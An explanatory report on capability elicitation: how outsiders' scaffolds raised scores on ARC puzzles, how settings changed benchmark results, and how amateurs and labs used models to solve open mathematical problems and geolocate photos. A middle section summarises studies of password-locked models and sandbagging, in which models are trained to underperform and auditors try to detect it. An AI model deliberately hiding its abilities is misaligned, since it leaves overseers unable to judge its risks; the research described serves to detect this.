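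Individual estimates are uncertain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that the papers they drew on may have favoured tests that suited the method being promoted. The figure for step-by-step prompting relies on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. A better-trained large model would have been harder to beat, and data from newer models gave much smaller gains. The tenfold rule implied a gain of 1.2 million on one maths test for cleaned scientific text combined with a vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

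The unit also doesn't work for many scaffolds. If a bare model can't play Minecraft at all, no amount of extra training compute gives a meaningful C′. The gains also can't be safely multiplied, because Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several methods help with the same task. Combining step-by-step prompting, with a gain of 9, and answer-picking, with a gain of 26, may therefore give less than their product of 234.

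Much of the evidence also comes from developers, since OpenAI and Google created several of the enhancements in the table. The survey is therefore better evidence of how cheaply a finished model can be improved than of how much outsiders have improved one. To measure outsiders' contribution, it helps to have a neutral party score the same model on the same test with and without an outsider's additions.

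### The ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI, designed by the AI researcher François Chollet, is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs commercial models with a plain prompt and checks outsiders' systems on puzzles that it keeps off the internet.

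In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 short computer programs for each puzzle. Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes the method. The prompt of about 30,000 tokens contained handwritten examples of careful reasoning. GPT-4o was bad at reading colours in images, so it received each grid as text as well as an image. After about 5,000 attempts, Greenblatt's software picked the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o their output on the example grids, and had it try some 3,000 times to fix them. The software then took the most common answer among the programs that got all the examples right.

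The system solved 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles. Doubling the number of programs added about 3 percentage points, and the repair step solved about a fifth of the remaining puzzles. The work took six days and cost about $40,000 in OpenAI fees.

Readers quickly found problems. An older system had scored about as well on the public puzzles but only 34% on the hidden ones, and Greenblatt agreed that the claim to a record had been premature. The public puzzles were also on GitHub, so GPT-4o had probably seen them in training. Results on the hidden puzzles largely resolved that concern. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists Greenblatt's system at 42% on the public set and 43% on the hidden one, compared with 9% and 5% for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. The version tested used only 2,048 programs per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub*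 (2024).

Some commenters thought Greenblatt had done the thinking and left GPT-4o the routine work. Greenblatt replied that building a structure around a model and letting it try many times doesn't mean the builder did the cognitive work, just as schools and design software don't do an engineer's work. The scaffold contained no solutions to the hidden puzzles, so GPT-4o must have found the rules. But a person had studied this kind of puzzle and designed the representations for it. Greenblatt warned that heavy elicitation on ARC might not transfer to more important tasks.

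Jeremy Berman, a start-up founder, read Greenblatt's post and wondered whether the best models might already have the understanding to solve ARC if someone "poked and prodded" them enough, as he recalls in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. He had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs, kept those that did best on the examples, and gave them back to the model to write new variants. Claude scored 14% with a plain prompt. Berman's system, using up to 500 programs per puzzle, scored 53.6%, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

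ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, came out in 2025. Its rules were often too awkward to express as programs, so Berman switched to plain English and to xAI's model Grok 4. In Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Grok 4 first writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. Other copies of the model test each set by following it on the example grids. If none is perfect, the model revises the best five separately, then combines them into five new sets.

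The third outsider was Poetiq, a start-up that announced a result with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its open-source system repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it and uses the feedback to improve it, a method ARC Prize (2025) calls a refinement loop. Greenblatt's and Berman's systems work on the same principle.

| Outsider | Model and test | Model alone | With scaffold | Work or cost per puzzle with scaffold |
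|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% | 2,048 programs |
| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ARC-AGI-1 | 14% | 53.6% | Up to 500 programs |
| Berman, 2025 | Grok 4, ARC-AGI-1 | About 68% | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Berman, 2025 | Grok 4, ARC-AGI-2 | About 16% | 29.4% | Up to 40 sets of instructions |
| Poetiq, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | About $31 |

ARC Prize produced the baselines for GPT-4o and Claude itself, using a plain prompt, so they are not the developers' best efforts. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives xAI's own figure for Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2 as 15.9%. That is close to the figure in The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, which also puts the cost of running Grok 4 by itself at about $1 per puzzle on the easier set and $2 to $4 on the harder one.

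The choice of baseline matters most for Poetiq. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro alone, which cost $0.81 per puzzle, Poetiq gained 23 points at about 38 times the price. But Google also offered Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for much longer. It scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq beat that result, Google's best, by 9 points at less than half the price. One observer objected that the solver was specific to ARC and might not help with anything else. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the system that produced it was general, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

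Google clearly knew that Gemini 3 could do better on these puzzles with more computing, since it sold a product that did so. It is less clear what OpenAI knew in 2024, but it had strong reason to expect some gain. Two years earlier, Google's DeepMind had shown with the programming system AlphaCode that a model does far better when it writes thousands of programs and filters them than when it writes a few. The size of the gain was harder to foresee, and even Greenblatt, who had designed the repair step, was surprised by how much that step helped. In these cases, outsiders found better ways to use models whose general abilities the developers already knew about. The cases have an advantage over the GPT-3 stories because a third party measured the difference.

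Developers soon caught up. An IntuitionLabs table lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, slightly above Poetiq, and Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1%. In ARC Prize's offline competition for outsiders, the best score on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's entry reached that score and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Three other teams also passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Competitors may retrain the open-weight models they use, so these scores reflect new learning as well as elicitation.

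### When the settings decide the score

Ordinary differences between scaffolds can change a model's score substantially. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), by Florian Brand and Jean-Stanislas Denain, reports the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. An outsider who reports a five-point gain on such a test may have found only the usual difference between two scaffolds.

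The settings caused a public disagreement in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Leading models had been scoring below 1% in ARC Prize's tests, and its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did badly, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

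*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed low scores to the test software. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move and another, called compaction, that condenses a conversation when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

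ARC Prize now reports results from two set-ups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the developer's own system for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard set-up, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's system, at about $19,000. When the model used little reasoning, it scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% with OpenAI's system. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with OpenAI's system, according to Faisal.

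In this case, unlike the usual one, the outside tester had underestimated the model and the developer knew how to get more from it. ARC Prize used a plain interface because it wanted to compare all companies' models in the same way. But the 99.9% is the more relevant score for someone who wants to know the most a model can do, and someone checking a safety claim needs to know which set-up produced the reassuring number.

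### Hiding an ability to see who can find it

The ARC results show that GPT-4o could solve at least 43% of the hidden puzzles. A better scaffold might have raised that figure, but nobody knows the model's true limit. To measure how much an elicitation method misses, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

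Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to fully recover locked skills. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, including skills locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns from a grade on each, often worked too, even though nobody had shown the model a good answer.

Their method becomes unreliable without good examples, which people would be unable to write if the model's hidden ability exceeded their own. Reinforcement learning can make up for missing examples only if the model sometimes produces a good answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. A tester can therefore be fairly confident of recovering a hidden ability to do school mathematics, but much less confident of recovering an ability to do research that no human has yet managed.

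A lock added by fine-tuning may also be easier to undo than an obstacle that arose in ordinary training. The locked model had recently been able to do the task, and a small amount of further training had taught it to respond as if it could not. Nobody had locked GPT-4o's ability to solve ARC puzzles, yet eliciting it took examples, thousands of attempts and a program that checked the results, and most of the harder puzzles still went unsolved.

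*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the main result but found harder cases. It repeated the exercise with ordinary password locks and with a tougher kind that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is absent. Good prompting recovered the ability under both locks on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked against the tougher lock on a programming task.

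In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train some models to underperform and another try to identify them. Training on a single correct example consistently restored the full performance of the underperforming models. But it sometimes raised the scores of the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform. Prompting was unreliable in that exercise, so a member of the public who can only type into a chat window is at a disadvantage compared with someone who can fine-tune.

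### More computing, better software, or something nobody else has

Goemans and colleagues classify improvements that don't come from a better base model by what the outsider adds. An inference gain comes from more computing power while the model answers. A systems gain comes from tools, prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning for a narrow use. An asset gain comes from restricted data or equipment.

The division is useful because different groups of people can obtain each kind of gain. Inference gains are available to anyone with money. They can also make up for a smaller model. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, which performed about as well as OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3-mini once a program repeatedly combined its candidate answers. Systems gains take skill to discover, but anyone can copy a published scaffold for free. Very few organisations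 can obtain asset gains, and outsiders may never hear of them.

Most real cases combine several kinds of gain, and Greenblatt's figures are detailed enough to separate two of them. GPT-4o solved 25% of the test sample with the simplest prompt and 1,024 programs per puzzle, and 50% with the full method and about 8,000 programs. Greenblatt's estimates of how the score grows with more programs imply that the simplest prompt would have reached about 32% with 8,000. By that estimate, about 7 of the 25 added points were an inference gain, and the other 18 came from better prompts and the repair step. Greenblatt would have needed an estimated 1.5 million programs per puzzle, over 180 times as many as the full method used, to reach 50% through computing power alone.

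There is little evidence on how much assets such as specialised data improve a model. Goemans and colleagues say that specialised data can help as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute, citing the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. The survey's closest example is cleaned scientific text. Under the tenfold rule, its estimated gain was equivalent to 1,700 times the training compute on one maths test but only 5 times on two easier ones. The text came from papers that were not secret, and the higher figure is among the estimates that Davidson and colleagues themselves distrust. A government may still be able to do startling things with a model and its own classified data, but no one has publicly measured how much such data would help.

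### Whether the base model still sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, which is that these numbers could be right and still make little difference to the risk. On this view, a scaffold only brings a model closer to a limit set by its training, so anyone worried about dangerous abilities should watch the base models. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known scaffolds were built on the strongest or nearly the strongest models of their time.

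The ARC results provide good evidence for the sceptic's view. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% with GPT-4o would take about 2 million programs per puzzle, and attributed much of the difficulty to the model's poor vision and careless coding. No 2024 scaffold fixed those faults, but later models did. Poetiq's 54% on ARC-AGI-2 was the best score for only a few weeks before a new Google model beat it by 23 points without outside help. ARC Prize found that refinement loops still require the base model to know enough about the subject. It also expected developers to build the general-purpose loops into their own products, in which case stronger models would arrive with earlier scaffolds already included.

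On the first set of ARC puzzles, whether outsiders had less to add to better models depends on how the gain is measured. Scaffolds added 38 points to GPT-4o and about 40 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 12 to Grok 4, which already solved 68% alone and so had little room to improve. Of the puzzles each model failed by itself, the scaffolds solved 40% for GPT-4o, 46% for Claude and 36% for Grok 4, which is hardly any decline. Both trends are only suggestive, because the three scaffolds and their budgets differed.

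A fairer comparison puts the same scaffold on two models. Poetiq reported that its system brought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to about the same accuracy, with Opus costing roughly twice as much. Opus had the better score by itself, 37.6% against 31%, but gained less from the scaffold, about 16 points against Gemini's 23. Earlier, weaker models showed the opposite pattern. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting helped large models more than small ones, and that the smallest models in one study struggled to learn to use tools at all.

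Goemans and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results. As models improve, basic help such as a standard tool adds less, because the model can manage without it. Elaborate scaffolds, with many steps and wide access to tools, may add more, because only a capable model can carry out such a process reliably. This fits the history of step-by-step prompting, which did nothing for the smallest models, greatly improved those of 2022 and is now built in. The explanation remains a conjecture for the newest scaffolds, since nobody has published results from running one elaborate scaffold across a long series of models.

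Their direct reply to the sceptic is that even if the strongest base model fixes the highest level anyone can reach, cheap improvements let more people reach the levels below it, some of which may already be dangerous. Results on ARC-AGI-2 about a year apart give an idea of the speed. In late 2025 Poetiq scored 54% using one of the best commercial models, at about $31 per puzzle. In December 2026 *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard from an open-weight Qwen model, running for twelve hours on four modest graphics processors with no internet connection. A newer base model and some retraining account for part of that score. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design, inference and training rather than any single component.

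## 2025 and 2026: amateurs solve open mathematical problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists many of them on a website with a forum for each. Some are famous, but others attracted almost no attention until the site listed them. Some problems marked "open" had already been solved in journal papers that nobody had connected with them.

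This embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025, when its employees announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. Heise online's *Creative solution* reports that Bloom and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, soon clarified that the model had only found published solutions. Scientific American reported that AI tools had still helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" column since that October, mostly by finding earlier work.

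Late in 2025, Liam Price, who had no advanced training in mathematics, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, began giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from the site. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* credits them with starting the craze for trying AI on Erdős problems. An AI researcher then gave each of them a subscription to ChatGPT Pro, whose models work on a question for much longer.

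OpenAI already suspected that its models could solve open problems, since its employees had wrongly announced that one had. Better evidence came in January 2026, when Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to prove Erdős problem 281. Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. OpenAI knew that its models could do some original mathematics by the time Price made his best-known discovery that April.

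### One prompt and problem 1196

Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed problem 1196 in the 1960s. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} is not, because 4 and 6 both divide 12. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) over its members n, using natural logarithms. For {4, 6, 9} the score is

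1/(4 log 4) + 1/(6 log 6) + 1/(9 log 9) ≈ 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.32.

Jared Lichtman of Stanford proved in 2022 that the set of all primes has the highest possible score, about 1.64. Problem 1196 asks about sets whose members are all large. Erdős and his colleagues conjectured that if every member is at least x, the score is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Lichtman had proved an upper limit of about 1.399 but could not lower it further.

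Price knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on Monday 13 April 2026. His prompt appears in a Hacker News discussion started by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. He told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of its ability to write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asked for a full proof or disproof. He repeated that the argument might need novel elements, but gave no mathematical hint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds, then took another 30 minutes to write up the result as a paper.

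The proof led to a method that Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, set out as a random process. The process starts from a whole number and keeps dividing. From n it moves to n/q with probability

Λ(q)/log n,

where Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. From 12, the process moves to 6 with probability log 2/log 12 ≈ 0.28, to 3 with the same probability, and to 4 with probability log 3/log 12 ≈ 0.44. Each number in the resulting sequence divides all the earlier ones, so the sequence can include at most one member of a primitive set. A sequence that starts from 12 may pass through 4 or 6, for example, but never both.

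The process can also run in reverse, starting at 1 and multiplying. It then reaches each large number n with a probability very close to 1/(n log n), which is what n contributes to Erdős's score. The score of a primitive set of large numbers is therefore very close to the probability that the process reaches a member of the set. Since no probability exceeds 1, the score cannot exceed 1 by much.

Earlier researchers had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor. Tao's blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026) explains that this favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, which made the upper bound too high. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had tried the problem "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The von Mangoldt function was standard in related areas of number theory, but nobody had applied it to this question.

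Price thought GPT-5.4 Pro's solution looked right and sent it to Barreto, who realised it was important and alerted experts. Lichtman described the raw proof as "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out the argument. He and Tao then shortened the proof, and the company Math Inc. checked a version in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and four others used the method to settle several related conjectures. For one of these, problem 1217, a similar unaided run of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof.

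Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which for him means explaining it and relating it to other work. In this case AI made generating and verifying the proof very fast, but digesting it still took experts' time. If Price had not known Barreto, the proof might have stayed in a chat log, where OpenAI would have had no easy way to distinguish it from the many false proofs its models produce.

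### Luck, and what OpenAI had tried

Success from a single prompt does not show how many attempts would usually be necessary. In the forum for Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao first wondered whether the model had been lucky, since people were running thousands of instances on Erdős problems and reporting mainly the successes. He suggested repeating the experiment without internet access, and asked anyone who did so to announce it beforehand and report the failures too.

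The consultancy Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten times, asking it not to search the internet, and shared the results. On a quick reading, Tao found that eight runs had produced a claimed proof, each in 38 to 67 minutes. One of the other two stopped after about two minutes, possibly because of a fault. Almost all the runs used a random chain of divisors, though none highlighted the von Mangoldt process. The claimed proofs could contain errors, but even if only half of them were sound, the model could solve the problem fairly reliably, so Price had needed little luck once he asked it.

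Lichtman wrote in the forum that he had periodically raised a related question with Noam Brown of OpenAI, and more recently with Freddie Manners of Google DeepMind. Their attempts, on a difficult optimisation problem that arose from Lichtman's own approach, had produced mixed results in small cases. Price instead gave GPT-5.4 Pro the original problem, which left the model free to take a different approach. Brown may have used weaker models, so the experts' version of the problem may not have been the obstacle. Still, Lichtman's account suggests that someone at OpenAI knew of the problem but did not know that the company's product could solve it.

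This is a good case by the four questions for any reported discovery. Price used the commercial product without a special scaffold, he did not work at OpenAI, and others repeated the result. Barreto was also still a student, although he had said he would soon join OpenAI's science team.

### Counting the failures

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao as saying in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not." Price's experience varied widely. Another problem, number 851, took him more than 20 follow-up prompts and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of model time.

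Several records of AI attempts include the failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, which The Decoder reported in January 2026. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching program on every Erdős statement then in a public collection of problems written in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom selected some of the hardest and most interesting conjectures from 652 open problems on Bloom's site. They gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300, and accepted only proofs that passed a Lean checker.

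| Record | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanisvili and Seven | Attempts at Erdős problems in their database | 1% to 2% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 formal statements, some of them parts or variants of one problem | 9 |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, main test | 68 conjectures, five models | 2 by GPT-6 Astra, none by the other four |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, extra attempts included | The same 68 conjectures, GPT-6 Astra only | 5 |

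These rates are not directly comparable. Bloom has said that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. The 68 conjectures were much harder, and he judged that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model could also find a correct argument but fail the test because it could not write the argument in Lean.

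GPT-6 Astra attempted some conjectures more than once, and its success rate varied widely among them. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third conjecture in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed to solve 56 others in two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

For most of these conjectures, a few more attempts with the same model achieved nothing, so trying a different problem was often a better use of money. Similarly, varied prompts reveal more than repeated ones when successes cluster on certain prompts. Amateurs who pick problems at random are well suited to this search because their efforts cost the developer nothing extra and they don't risk a professional reputation by trying problems that experts consider hopeless.

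The failure rates also help to distinguish not knowing that a model can do research mathematics from not knowing which problems it can solve. At a success rate of 1% to 2%, a list of 650 problems should yield about 7 to 13 solutions, but the rate does not identify which problems will be solved. In April 2026, OpenAI knew that its model could do research mathematics, but not which problems it could solve. In 2020, by contrast, it had probably missed a general way of getting GPT-3 to reason.

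OpenAI may still have learned something about its model's general level from the solution to problem 1196. Earlier AI solutions were mostly to neglected problems, but several specialists had worked on this one. Anyone who judged GPT-5.4 Pro by those earlier successes would probably have underestimated it. But Tao came to think that the problem was easier than its history suggested. If he is right, the solution is weaker evidence that the model was better than expected.

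### A counterexample during the World Cup final

The best-known mathematical discovery made with a released model in 2026 came from an employee of the model's developer. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem.

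The Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939, concerns maps that send each point to a new point by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near a point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map keeps nearby points apart. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) states the conjecture as the claim that a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse. Such a map could then never send two different points to the same place.

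Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

u³z + y²u(1 + 3u),

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u),

2x − 3x²y − x³z,

where u = 1 + xy. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and in every higher dimension too, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case remained open.

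Almost anyone could check the counterexample, so it could be accepted quickly. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that others had verified it by the next morning in London. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, published a computer-checked verification dated 20 July. Tao considered the counterexample extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

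How Alpöge and Fable found the refutation is less clear. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that it had taken more than a one-line prompt, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Anthropic later disclosed that the prompt had included encouragement. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the user SonOfLilit tried to see the reasoning by having one copy of Fable write a guide to reaching the known answer and another copy follow it. The second copy reached the answer with these hints, but this doesn't show that Fable originally took the same route.

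Anthropic already rated the model very highly. The Next Web describes Fable 5 as the public version of Claude Mythos, which the company had once called too capable to release. There is no public sign that Anthropic knew of the counterexample before Alpöge's work, so this was probably another case in which the developer did not know its model could solve one particular problem. The episode is evidence that Anthropic's earlier tests had not found everything the model could do. It is only weak evidence that the public finds abilities a company misses, because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, although the question came from an outside colleague.

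The proof of problem 1196 also gave mathematicians a method they could apply elsewhere, whereas the Jacobian counterexample settled the question without showing why such a map exists. Mathew told Fortune that it "would be nice to be able to tell a story".

### Telling the model not to give up

Nine days before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public along with its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians had proposed in the 1970s. The conjecture was that any network of points joined by lines has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice, provided no single line is the only link between two parts of the network. For the edges of a cube, the outlines of the six faces are such a collection, because each edge borders two faces.

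OpenAI published its prompt, which Howlett (2026) describes in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The prompt told the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents (copies of the model working in parallel), not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend "at least 8 hours" before considering giving up. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that most of the prompt was meant to get the model to put in the necessary effort.

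Mathematicians who used chatbots had met the same difficulty. Howlett reports that, in their experience, a model will often respond that people have already failed to find a proof instead of looking for a new one. Price had addressed this three months earlier by banning internet searches in the prompt and asking for something novel. The similarity suggests that OpenAI adopted the technique from its users, but its engineers could easily have found it themselves. New employees may also have brought such techniques to the company. Barreto planned to join, and Boris Alexeev, who co-wrote the paper on problem 1196, listed OpenAI as his affiliation.

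An experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026 used similar instructions. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which was then unproved, states that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. The model tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and about 60 agents worked for a day and a half while he sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

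Anthropic thinks the encouraging messages helped, but its account does not separate their effect from that of the extra agents and time, which would probably have helped by themselves. Measuring the effect of the wording would require running the same model for the same time with and without those messages.

When judging a model by its test score, it matters how much effort the test allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures when given one attempt and $300 for each. OpenAI got the same model to prove a famous conjecture by asking for many agents and at least eight hours of work. The problems were different, so the proof does not contradict the score, but a reader who knew only the score might have thought the model incapable of such a proof.

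### Whether discovery has moved back inside the laboratories

OpenAI had found the cycle double cover proof by the time the public got GPT-5.6 Sol, so users could not surprise the company with that result. OpenAI has since announced many more results from models that people outside the company could not freely use. On 1 August 2026, it reported ten mathematical advances by Astra, then unreleased, including solutions to three Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine.

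A much larger release followed in October. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that an unreleased internal model had produced 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt. It had used about 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many of the new results came with Lean proofs, so their correctness was not in serious doubt. Mathematicians would need months to work out which results contained important new ideas.

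Calculating a success rate from the list of 372 successes would also require the number of problems the model failed to solve. But the release shows that OpenAI was now searching systematically for mathematical abilities before the public could. A developer has the newest model first, can afford to run it on hundreds of problems, and can use Lean to reject false proofs automatically. It also has a commercial reason to look, since mathematical results advertise the model.

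By the autumn of 2026, discovery on the hardest problems had therefore largely moved back to the laboratories. Outsiders kept working with the models they could buy. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems* describes people using their AI subscriptions to attack open problems over the Thanksgiving weekend in November. With a total that large, it is again unclear how important the individual problems were, but the total suggests that OpenAI's own searches had left plenty for the public to find.

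## 2025 and 2026: risky abilities found by the public, attackers and government testers

The amateurs who solved Erdős problems wanted people to hear about it, but discoveries of abilities that could help someone do harm may be less public, because attackers hide what they do and government testers publish only part of what they learn. The developer may also have known about such an ability all along and misjudged how people would use it.

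### Finding where a photograph was taken

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. While reasoning about an uploaded picture, the models could zoom in on part of it, crop it, read any text and search the web for clues. By the next day, people were uploading photos and asking where they were taken. In a post quoted by The Statesman, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said he had removed the location data from a photo and typed "geoguess this". He called the results "very freaky". The phrase comes from GeoGuessr, a game where players guess locations from street-level images. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) credited users with discovering the ability.

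Users needed no skill to get o3 to work out where a photo was taken. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, reports getting good guesses on the $20-a-month plan by typing "Guess where this photo was taken". Willison first had to switch off ChatGPT's memory, because the model otherwise used details from earlier conversations. Such anecdotes are hard to judge without knowing whether the tester did the same, since a model with access to a user's home town can place a photo of the user's garden without recognising anything in it.

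Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player rated just below the game's top division, played five rounds against o3. The model guessed closer in only two rounds, but those two guesses were close enough to give it a slightly higher total score (Willison, 2025, *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*). Five rounds are too few to show which was better, but the match suggests that o3 was about as good as a strong amateur. Patterson also put false GPS coordinates in some of the image files. When reminded to read them, o3 noticed that they pointed to suburban Bangkok while the photo showed a coffee-growing region in the Andes, which is good evidence that it was using the picture itself.

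In a test described in heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, ChatGPT examined a picture for about a minute and a half and still gave the wrong place. That June, Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, asked 20 models to locate 25 unpublished travel photos. Only o3 and two versions of o4-mini did better than Google Lens, an image search tool, and they were only slightly better. When Bellingcat repeated the test in August, Google's AI Mode came first, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse than the older o4-mini.

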